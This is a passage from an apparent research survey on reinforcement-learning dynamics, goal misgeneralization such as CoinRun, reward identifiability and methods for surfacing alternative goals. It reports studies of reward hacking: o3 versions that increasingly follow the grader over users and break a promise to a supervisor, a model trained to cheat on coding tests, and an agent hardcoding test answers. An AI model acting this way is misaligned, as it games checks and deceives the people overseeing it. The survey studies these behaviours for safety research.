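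A small experiment in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), which Zhong calls mostly a toy project, comes closest to mapping alternative outcomes. Zhong trained a 2-billion-parameter model in 60 separate runs, with the same prompts in the same order, and let the model choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. The prompts were mostly about the model itself. All 60 runs ended somewhat differently. Some models claimed to have feelings, one produced hyphenated word salad, and another praised its own answer as "complete and well-structured". Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5. Afterward, the identities the models gave ranged from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

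The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, measures how incomplete such a map is. The chance that the next run produces a new outcome is roughly the share of runs whose outcome occurred only once. If all 60 personas count as different, that share is 100 percent, so the 60 runs have barely begun to cover the possibilities. But 60 runs cover both answers well if the only question is whether a model claims to have feelings. The variety is also unusually large because the model can award itself a 9 for anything, so the reward hardly favors any behavior over another and the set of near-optimal policies is huge.

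Pretraining also depends on a random seed, but few people can afford to repeat it with different ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models pretrained with different seeds. The predictions first became more alike during training, then diverged sharply. Those of larger models later converged again, but those of smaller models did not. So large models pretrained with different seeds may be more similar starting points for reinforcement learning than small ones, at least in their word probabilities.

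### Returning an enumerated policy to training

Enumeration finds candidate policies but doesn't show how likely training is to produce each one. Repeated training gives those probabilities but misses rare candidates. One way to combine the two methods is to start ordinary training from an enumerated policy, without the diversity reward or the forced direction, and check whether training changes the policy. The table shows what would happen in the maze with plain REINFORCE, which reinforces whatever earned a reward.

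| Enumerated policy | Effect of further training | Outcome of ordinary training from a balanced start? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower route | stays | yes |
| Upper route with bumps | loses the bumps | no |
| Coin-flipper | drifts to one of the routes | no |
| Corner-sitter | stays | no |

The test correctly rejects the wall-bumper and the coin-flipper. The corner-sitter passes because it never earns a reward and so has nothing to learn from. Passing shows that training wouldn't leave a policy, but it doesn't show that training would reach it. A policy that fails can still be a real outcome if training runs stop before they converge.

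Whether a policy appears stable also depends on the training algorithm and the step size. An algorithm that reinforces only better-than-average results would not change the coin-flipper, because both of its routes earn exactly the average. If the test uses the tiny step size from the end of a normal run, almost any policy will appear stable.

Two experiments come close to this test. Braun and colleagues trained policies on a varied set of robot motions without a diversity reward, and the policies became alike again. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) started with a policy that had learned from demonstrations to reach several of the four goals in a navigation task. After the researchers rotated the reward landscape, fine-tuning with DPPO kept only some of those goals. This is evidence that ordinary training discards alternatives it starts with.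 But the reward had changed, and the alternatives were parts of one policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether a separate policy for one of the lost goals would have kept reaching it.

Estimating what share of starting points leads to P is harder. *Neural Thickets* (2026) measures a related quantity, the proportion of random weight changes around a pretrained model that improve its performance on a task. It finds that specialists in many tasks lie densely around the pretrained weights. But density alone doesn't determine where training ends up. In the two-weight example, almost every run ends at one of the same two minima, although all four are equally good.

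Splitting, a technique for simulating rare events, could estimate the share with less compute than full reruns. Suppose 1 percent of runs end on the lower route, and those runs already lean toward it after a tenth of training. Someone could stop 100 runs at that point and, if 10 lean toward the lower route, continue each of those five times with fresh randomness. If 5 of the 50 continuations end on the lower route, its estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. This takes as much compute as 10 + 45 = 55 full runs, while 55 ordinary runs would have only a 42 percent chance of showing the lower route even once.

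Splitting needs a target policy, and enumeration can provide one. How far a run leans toward the target can then be measured by its similarity to the enumerated policy. The estimate is too low if some runs switch to the target late. Continuations from the same checkpoint also share a history, so 50 of them give less information than 50 independent runs.

### Which traits grow during training

Another approach skips the final policies and asks what makes a given trait more or less common from one update to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact expression for the change. Let s be a score for how strongly an answer shows the trait, T the average score, and ω the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability. Then

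ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs].

The covariance is positive if the update favors answers with the trait. The second term is zero whenever an answer's score depends only on its text. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average in a population.

Suppose that a model receives a reward for correct answers, and that each prompt includes a hint from the user.

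| Answer | Share before | Factor ω | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, follows the hint | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Correct, ignores the hint | 10% | 1.2 | 12% |
| Wrong, follows the hint | 20% | 0.867 | 17.3% |
| Wrong, ignores the hint | 40% | 0.867 | 34.7% |

Following the hint becomes more common, rising from 50 to 53.3 percent, though the reward depends only on correctness.

Soubki and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on a half-billion-parameter model, using arithmetic questions with four options. They varied how often the hints in training were correct and used three seeds per condition. When at least half of the hints were correct, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes. Because the equation is an identity, this match shows that the sample estimates are accurate but doesn't test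 a theory. Computing ω also requires the updated model, so the equation explains each step only after it has happened and doesn't forecast where a run will end.

It does suggest a useful check on enumerated policies, which is how likely a training run is to sample each policy's strategy. In a table of fixed answers, a trait that no answer shows can't become more common. A language model gives nearly every answer some probability, but each run in this experiment sampled only 100 × 16 × 8 = 12,800 answers. If a strategy appears in one answer per million at the start and nothing else makes it more common, the chance that a run ever samples it is about 1.3 percent. Reinforcing other answers could make it more common, though, because the same weights produce every answer, and reinforcing one can raise the probability of others that the model never sampled.

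*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies a similar idea to competition between strategies. It splits each answer's probability into the total probability of its strategy and the answer's share within that strategy. An advantage shared by all strategies cancels out, so only relative advantages matter. Common algorithms such as GRPO amplify whichever strategy gets ahead. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also uses rich-get-richer dynamics to illustrate why the checkpoint before reinforcement learning matters.

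Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is a broader attempt to explain which traits spread. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. The aim is to find and remove the pressures behind misaligned traits. Enumeration can show that a strategy exists, but it doesn't explain why training would favor it. The framework has to start from a trait that someone has thought to measure, though, and a list of unexpected policies could suggest traits to measure.

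The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL* explores the same idea in a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse training has to be for it to win. On a log-log plot, the required diversity against the initial probability is nearly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the probability multiplies the required diversity by about the same factor.

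Results from one real training pipeline may not carry over to another. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught them that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. The later versions leaned more toward what the grader would reward. vigji (2026) tried to replicate this in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using published checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

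## Why different behavior and different goals come apart

A complete list of the behaviors that a training setup produces would not identify the goals it produces. Two policies with different goals can act identically throughout training, and thousands of policies can pursue the same goal in different ways.

### What it means for a policy to have a goal

A policy's goal here means the reward that the policy behaves as if it were maximizing, across all the situations it could meet and not only those in training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this the behavioral objective and defines it as the reward that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the policy's behavior. The policy need not desire the goal or represent it internally. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues,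 2022) likewise counts behavior as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well.

Taken literally, the definition implies that everything has a goal. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which perfectly maximizes a reward for behaving like a bottle cap. Attributing a goal to a policy is useful only if the goal is simpler than a list of the policy's actions and predicts what the policy will do in new situations.

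Some trained agents choose consistently between objects even when training has not constrained the choice. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach a particular object in a maze, such as a red cross, and trained most of them on a second object afterward. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, nearly all of them new to it, and recorded which one it reached first. When they gave each object one score per agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 percent of the pairs they had held back.

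Researchers disagree about whether networks have goals in any stronger sense. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the behavioral objective from a mesa-objective, which a network represents explicitly and uses to search among possible plans. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* defends goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many heuristics activated in different contexts, and that a goal is only a summary people impose on the resulting behavior. On this view, even an explicit inner objective may predict behavior badly. For example, a hospital's planning system might generate many plans for an operation and pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With enough plans to choose from, it may pick one in which the staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.

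Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for goals inside a language model as it wrote multi-step programs. They found a small set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose output encoded the next step before the model began to write it. Transplanting that output into a program in another language usually triggered the same operation there. The model kept recomputing the encoding from the prompt rather than holding it in memory. The encoding therefore counts as a goal under theories that require an explicit representation only when the goal causes behavior, but not under theories that require a continuously maintained state. Because the prompt spelled out the steps, these experiments provide little evidence about goals that training instills.

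Whichever side is right, enumerating policies by their behavior in training can miss differences in their goals. If goals are just patterns of behavior, those patterns extend to situations outside training, and if goals are inner structures, a search that records only behavior doesn't measure them.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. If the coin is always at the right end, the goals "get the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behavior.

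Let R be the intended reward, for getting the coin, and R′ the other one, for going right. Write V for the expected return and argmax V for the set of policies that maximize it. A policy π shows goal misgeneralization if

- in training, π is in both argmax V(R) and argmax V(R′);
- after training, π is in argmax V(R′) but not in argmax V(R).

The problem is worse in real training, which only gets close to a maximum. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for R′ falls short of the best return on R by more than a constant C. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing, and training may stop at any policy within 0.01 of the optimum. A policy that pursues R′ everywhere is optimal on the other 99 percent and loses at most 1 on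 each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most 0.01 and training may stop there. If 90 percent of later levels are distinguishing and C is 0.5, the policy can lose more than 0.45 on average after training. The paper's theorem shows that training could accept such a policy, but it doesn't show that training will find one.

In the original experiment, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right end next to a wall (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). When they moved the coin to a random accessible place, the agent still dodged enemies competently but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Several seeds gave the same result. The agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they may not have ignored it entirely.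 Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

An agent could also have learned to head for the end wall rather than to go right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time. But the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. At least three goals fit the training behavior (reaching the coin, going right and reaching the wall), and the policy and the critic had learned different ones.

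An agent can miss the coin because it gets stuck, so missing the coin isn't enough to count as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition also requires the trajectory to be more probable for an agent pursuing some reward than for a "device" that reacts to its surroundings in a fixed way. In a grid world, they calculated a 99.99 percent probability that the policy was an agent when it walked efficiently to the goal's old position, and 7 percent when it mostly wandered. The definition requires a low reward too, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never define how low it must be.

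### Why no descriptor of training behavior can separate them

Suppose two policies choose every action with the same probability in every state that either of them reaches in training. The probability of a trajectory τ is

P(τ) = P(s₀) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The first and last factors depend only on the environment, and the middle one is the same for both policies by assumption. So each training trajectory has the same probability under both policies, and their occupancy measures in training are equal.

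Apart from sampling noise, every descriptor computed from those trajectories must then be equal too, whether it is foot contact, an autoencoder's code or AutoQD's embedding. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the policies is zero. DOMiNO's reward for moving away from each other is also zero, because the policies have the same expected features. A discriminator can't tell them apart better than chance, which earns a reward of 0. DGPO's scale doesn't start at zero, but the pair gets the same score as two copies of one policy.

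In MAP-Elites, the policy that seeks the coin and the policy that goes right fall into the same cell with equal returns, so the archive keeps only the one found first or, if returns are noisy, the one that happened to score higher. This is true even if the search finds both policies many times.

A miniature CoinRun shows how many policies can behave identically in training. Five squares lie in a row, and the agent starts in the middle and can move left or right. The coin is always at the right end in training but could also be at the left end. A state consists of the agent's position and the coin's. A deterministic policy that fetches the coin in training acts in only two states before reaching it. Training never tests the policy's action in the six other states where the agent has not reached the coin, so 2⁶ = 64 policies share the same training behavior. When the coin is at the left end,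 16 of them fetch it, 16 run to the right end, and 32 move back and forth between two squares.

Occupancy measures merged the upper-route policies in the three-by-three maze in the same way. This merging was useful there, but it is a flaw when the untested states matter later.

The counts of 16, 16 and 32 aren't probabilities, however, because training is more likely to produce some of the policies that fit than others. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes this point with a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit addition problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets most of the others wrong, but trained networks generalize anyway.

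Those preferences don't always lead to a single goal. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, varying only the seed. When the agents were then offered a green line and a yellow gem, most still navigated well, but many preferred the line and others the gem. This is probably because yellow appears in both the red and green channels of an image, and each agent had learned to rely on one or the other. In a separate batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was both highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem over a yellow line. So the same training setup can produce agents with different goals, some of them rare, even if a record of training behavior shows only agents that go to the line.

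A search can fail to distinguish two policies even if they sometimes behave differently in training. A rare difference, such as the delivery robot opening the medicine cabinet, may barely change the descriptor, so both policies can fall in the same cell.

Ridge Rider compares weights instead of behavior, so it could return both policies as separate end points. But nothing steers its search toward the second one. Changing the weights in a direction that affects only unvisited states doesn't change the training loss, so the curvature in that direction is zero and there is no ridge to follow.

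### Thousands of gaits, one goal

The opposite error is to mistake varied behavior for varied goals. The search that built Cully and colleagues' archive for the six-legged robot selected every gait for walking forward fast, so a list sorted by goal would have a single entry. One could also argue that a fixed rhythm of leg movements has only the trivial goal of being that rhythm, as with the bottle cap, but then the archive contains no interesting goals. Either way, coverage and QD-score don't measure how many goals a search has found.

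Different behavior can matter a lot even when the goal is the same. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe controllers that switch each motor fully on or off. These earn the same return on standard benchmarks as controllers with smooth movements, but they could damage a real robot. The paper also describes simple oscillators that move a robot's legs without using any sensors. The oscillators are competitive with learned policies on the usual benchmarks and keep working under sensor noise, which sharply degrades the learned policies. An engineer would want to know about both differences, but neither is evidence that the controllers have different goals.

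Skill discovery is a better candidate for producing varied goals, since skills at different corners of the state-distribution polytope are optimal for different rewards. But each corner is usually optimal for many rewards, and we can't tell from the skill which of them a policy trained on the task would pursue.

Imperfect competence makes it even harder to infer a goal from behavior. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid containing a useless key. The model reached the exit in 98.9 percent of attempts but picked up the key in 17 percent, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. This behavior could come from a goal of collecting keys or from distraction. Arghal and colleagues warn that a consistent failure may likewise reflect limited ability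 rather than a different goal.

### How much behavior reveals about a reward

Knowing a policy's action in every state of an environment is not enough to recover the policy's reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) shows exactly which rewards remain possible.

The best-known way to change a reward without changing the optimal behavior is potential shaping. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state, with 0 for states where the episode ends, and replace the reward by

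R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

One example is a chain of three states, A, B and C. In A and B the agent can wait or advance to the next state, and the episode ends at C. The original reward is 1 for entering C and 0 otherwise. Here γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 5.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in A | 0 | 0.9 · 2 − 2 = −0.2 |
| Advance from A to B | 0 | 0.9 · 5 − 2 = 2.5 |
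| Wait in B | 0 | 0.9 · 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| Advance from B to C | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |

The agent should still go to C, even though the shaped reward appears to favor reaching B and staying out of C. Advancing twice returns 2.5 − 0.9 · 4 = −1.1, while waiting forever in either A or B returns −2. Over an episode, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(A), so every policy that starts in A loses exactly 2 and their ranking stays the same.

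Other changes preserve the optimal behavior but not the whole ranking. In the chain, the reward can be any number y for entering B and any number x for entering C, as long as the reward for waiting is less than 0.1x in B and less than 0.1(y + 0.9x) in A. With the shaped rewards in the table, a penalty of 100 for each step of waiting would satisfy both conditions. Skalse and colleagues prove that the general version of this rule describes all the rewards that share a given set of optimal policies, so infinitely many rewards remain possible even when the optimal behavior in one environment is fully known.

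Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, so the original and shaped rewards express the same goal in different numbers. But if someone adds a shortcut from A straight to C, the reward for taking it could be anything, because the original chain had no such move. Two agents that were both optimal and behaved identically in the original chain can then act differently. An agent that gets 1 for entering C by any route takes the shortcut, while an agent that also loses 50 for using the shortcut keeps going through B.

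Langosco and colleagues borrow two terms for this distinction from earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning. Representational unidentifiability covers rewards that differ only in form, for example by a constant factor. Experimental unidentifiability covers rewards that fit all the observed behavior but would favor different behavior elsewhere, as in CoinRun.

Observing trajectories narrows down the reward less than knowing the whole policy does. In states that the optimal policy never visits, the reward can take almost any value, as long as it doesn't make going there worthwhile. Even a small change in the environment can make this ambiguity matter. Skalse and colleagues show that, if rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, then wherever an action has different effects in a new environment, a reward function that fitted the old environment perfectly can give that action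 any average reward.

### Do trajectories reveal more than scores?

Cherep and colleagues describe the general problem as an identification problem. Let M(π) be the score of a policy π, and let φ(π) be a property that someone cares about, such as the policy's strategy or values. If two policies have the same M but different φ, M does not identify φ. A behavioral test is a function B, computed from a policy's trajectories, whose value differs between two policies whenever φ does.

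In one example from Cherep and colleagues, two coding agents are given a bug to fix, and both pass every unit test. One agent hardcodes the expected answers for the failing cases, while the other repairs the algorithm. Their scores are the same, but the difference is visible in their edits. Cherep and colleagues conclude that evaluating trajectories is often necessary because outcomes don't show how an agent achieved them.

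This is a good argument for looking beyond scores, and it explains why quality-diversity search can distinguish two gaits of equal speed. The argument doesn't apply to goals if the trajectories come from training. If φ is the goal, the coin-seeker and the right-goer differ in φ but have the same distribution of training trajectories. Any B computed from those trajectories is therefore equal for both, so the test doesn't meet its own definition. Recording more of each episode, or using a better model to interpret it, doesn't help.

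Cherep and colleagues also call for environments that researchers can vary systematically, which does address the problem. Moving the coin distinguishes two policies that no amount of training data could distinguish. In principle, such experiments can even identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions, which Arghal and colleagues list: the agent observes everything, maximizes its reward perfectly and generalizes perfectly, and the experimenter can design the environments. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

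## Looking for differences outside the training distribution

If two policies behave identically throughout training, a difference in their goals can only show up in other situations. A search can therefore require every candidate to succeed on the training data and reward candidates for disagreeing with each other on data from outside the training distribution. Researchers developed this idea mainly for image classifiers, where the candidates are rules for labeling pictures.

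### DivDis: heads that must disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses the example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. In the training pictures, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier can label them all perfectly by relying on either the animal or the background. Training several networks separately doesn't help much in finding both classifiers, because the networks all tend to learn whichever feature is easier.

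Their method, DivDis, also uses unlabeled pictures in which the animals and backgrounds occur in other combinations.

1. Build a network with one shared body and several output layers, called heads. Each head is a separate classifier.
2. Train every head to label the training pictures correctly.
3. At the same time, run the heads on the unlabeled pictures and penalize the mutual information between each pair of heads.
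4. Also penalize any head whose answers on the unlabeled pictures stray from an expected mix, such as half cows and half camels.
5. Find the unlabeled pictures on which the heads disagree most, have a person label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

The mutual information between two heads is

Σ p(a, b) · ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))],

where p(a, b) is the share of unlabeled pictures that one head labels a and the other labels b. It is 0 if one head's answer gives no information about the other's.

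Suppose there are four unlabeled pictures, one for each combination of animal and background, and head 1 has learned to recognize the animal. Head 2 must label the cow on grass and the camel on sand correctly, because the training data contains such pictures. That leaves four ways for head 2 to label the other two pictures.

| Head 2's label for the cow on sand | Head 2's label for the camel on grass | Head 2's rule | Mutual information with head 1 |
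|---|---|---|---|
| cow | camel | goes by the animal | 0.69 |
| cow | cow | "camel" only for a camel on sand | 0.22 |
| camel | camel | "cow" only for a cow on grass | 0.22 |
| camel | cow | goes by the background | 0 |

The penalty pushes head 2 toward the background rule. A person who then labels the cow on sand settles which head to keep.

DivDis aims for independent answers because a head that always gives the opposite answer relies on the same feature. Such a head has the same mutual information with the original as an exact copy does, 0.69. A head that labels every unlabeled picture "cow" would have a mutual information of 0 with the original, which is why step 4 is needed.

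In one test, every waterbird in the training pictures appeared against water and every landbird against land. DivDis was right 82.4 percent of the time on the worst of its four combinations of bird and background. Two networks trained separately scored 34.8 percent, and choosing the better one with the same kind of labels raised this only to 36.0 percent. So the labels alone did not produce the gain, although DivDis also trained on the unlabeled pictures.

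### What came after DivDis

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) compares several such methods. An earlier method, by Damien Teney and colleagues, needs no unlabeled pictures. It trains several models and penalizes any two whose gradients with respect to the input line up, which happens when the same change to a picture would affect both models' answers. When Lee and colleagues implemented it themselves, it reached 33.4 percent on the bird test. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced another method, D-BAT, which trains a second model to fit the training data while contradicting the first on the other data.

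Benoit and colleagues found that DivDis and D-BAT depend heavily on which unlabeled pictures they get. For instance, if only the cow on sand and the camel on grass remain from the four-picture example, the animal rule and the background rule give opposite answers on every picture. Their mutual information is then 0.69, so DivDis penalizes the pair it should find, while D-BAT favors it. With all four pictures, DivDis favors the right pair, but D-BAT rewards more disagreement than the right pair has. In experiments, the wrong mix of pictures lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

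The choice of network mattered nearly as much, since replacing the best architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered performance by up to 20 points. Adding more heads did not recover the loss, and DivDis did worse with 64 heads.

Benoit and colleagues also show that a collection can be very diverse without containing a good rule. For example, there are seven ways to label four pictures such that any two agree on at most two pictures and none gets more than two right. The network's inductive bias must therefore favor sensible rules, because rewarding disagreement alone doesn't ensure that the search finds them.

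### Two candidate goals in CoinRun

The company Aligned AI applied the idea to reinforcement learning and tested it on CoinRun with the coin moved away from the right end. In the paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) looked for alternative reward functions instead of alternative policies.

Their agent first learned from ordinary levels which situations earned a reward. It then explored 50 new levels with randomly placed coins, moving mostly right and receiving no reward, and recorded its first 50 steps in each. An algorithm called ACE compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two hypotheses about the reward. One gave high scores for reaching the right end of the level and the other for reaching the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at a typical high-scoring image for each, which provides one bit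 of information. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 further levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Scripted moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| ACE, hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.7% |

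The scripted baseline, which stumbles to the right, gets the coin almost as often as an agent that gets it 59 percent of the time. A raw success rate is therefore little evidence of an agent's goal.

The result is promising for enumeration because the method listed candidate goals directly, and a person could easily tell them apart. But ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it arrived at these two hypotheses or whether it would find less familiar ones. It also explored and trained on the same kind of level as the test, while the standard agent did neither, so some of the gain may come from practice. And the researchers knew that the coin's position was the issue and supplied the levels that separated the two goals.

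### Searching for levels where a policy falls short

Minimax-regret training searches for such levels automatically. Ordinary training keeps the average regret (the shortfall from the best possible return) low, so a policy can keep a wrong goal that rarely reduces the return. Minimax training keeps regret low even on levels that an adversary picks to maximize it, and the adversary is free to pick exclusively levels where the wrong goal reduces the return.

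Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this closes the gap in principle. If the policy can observe the whole level, the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0, so a policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen.

They tested the idea on three grid worlds in which a mouse learns to navigate.

| Environment | Most training levels | Levels that separate the goals | Share of such levels that ordinary training needed |
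|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | cheese in the top left corner | cheese anywhere | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

In the last environment, only opening chests earns a reward, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting every key makes sense when keys are scarce but wastes time when there are ten.

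The regret-based methods keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train on those more often. One of them, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked if 1 percent of levels separated the goals, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL was robust in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals, provided it used the exact regret.

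Computing exact regret requires solving each level, which is feasible only in small worlds. The practical estimate subtracts the policy's current return from the highest return it has achieved on that level. With keys and chests, ACCEL using this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The mouse rarely earned a high return by chance when chests were scarce, so the estimate was lower than the true regret.

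The search also can't find a level that its generator never produces. When no training level separated the goals, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could move the cheese away from the corner or the dish, or change the numbers of keys and chests. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of the world may vary. The method also relies on the reward being correct in unusual levels, where mistakes in a reward function are most likely.

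A similar search could look for levels where two of the enumerated policies behave most differently. It would need no reward or estimate of regret, though a person would still have to judge which behavior was intended.

### Scoring each policy on many goals

After policies have faced new situations, one way to decide which differences between them matter is to score every policy on many candidate goals. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, do this for a population of policies, each trained on its own reward function. They evaluate every policy under every reward function and rescale the scores for each function so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. A policy's rescaled scores form its profile, and the distance between two policies is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their profiles.

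In the five-square version of CoinRun, suppose one candidate reward gives 1 for reaching the coin and the other gives 1 for reaching the right end. The population consists of a coin-seeker, a right-goer and an agent that stands still.

| Position of the coin | Coin-seeker's profile | Right-goer's profile | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, as in training | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Right half the time | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 0.2 |
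| Always left | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Profiles are useful because they leave out differences that don't affect any candidate goal. If the rewards depend only on position and speed, two gaits that reach the same places at the same speed have the same profile, even though sorting by foot contact might put them in separate cells. But profiles also leave out differences that would affect only goals missing from the list.

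Habitats uses language models to write the rewards. A planning model reads the scores and suggests what kind of goal is missing, and a second model turns the suggestion into code. Habitats keeps a reward if the policy trained on it scores higher on that reward than a random policy and every other policy in the population. Bolouri and colleagues tested Habitats on a card environment and three simulated control tasks, with three seeds each. The average distance between final profiles was 0.38, compared with 0.22 without the planning model and 0.16 when the rewards were written independently. In one example, a simulated cheetah learned to gallop backward.

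These averages aren't strictly comparable, because each method computed its profiles from its own rewards. A fairer test gave each method's policies ten new card tasks. A controller that switched among 15 fixed policies from Habitats beat policies trained from scratch in 62 percent of comparisons, despite having half as much training on the new tasks. The figures for the other two methods were 53 and 47 percent. This shows the Habitats policies are useful, but Habitats deliberately changes the reward, so its population doesn't show which goals a single reward could instill. One could study that by applying the same scoring to policies trained on one reward with different seeds.

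### Changing what a model believes

Changing a language model's beliefs, instead of its surroundings, can also reveal differences between policies. A model that does what its users want and one that does whatever its grader rewards behave alike as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by teaching models that users and the grader disagree.

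They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents swap the preferences. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how a model behaves, so the copies can't simply imitate an example. If R is the share of answers in style f, the measure is

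R(grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, users prefer f).

A positive value means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The users must have the opposite preference because a model told only that the grader likes a style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for that reason. The researchers used documents to convey these preferences because a model may recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

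Researchers used this method on four versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions shifted toward the grader, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The gap changed much less when the conflict was between two of those other parties, so the later versions hadn't simply become more suggestible.

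The researchers then studied honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

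In both cases, the documents assigned the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version was more honest than the early one under one belief and much less honest under the other, so a test that used only one belief would have ranked them differently depending on the belief.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the company's leadership. On short programming problems, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader, possibly because the original model already did. The method also detected a change in a model that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one style choice, that model's average gap in favor of the grader was 86 points,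 compared with 33 for the original model.

The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. vigji looked for the effect in Olmo 3 and did not find it. A small gap is ambiguous, because the model may not aim to satisfy the grader or may not have recalled the documents during the task. The comparison also covers only the parties someone thought to include.

The experiment also shows a limit of minimax training. An agent that heads for the corner fails as soon as a training level puts the cheese elsewhere. But a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward gets a high reward in every graded situation, so training on more of them won't correct it. Pursuing the grader's reward leads to different behavior from pursuing the intended goal only when there is no grader, when the grader makes mistakes, or when the model holds false beliefs about the grader.

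### Incompetence, noise and untested situations

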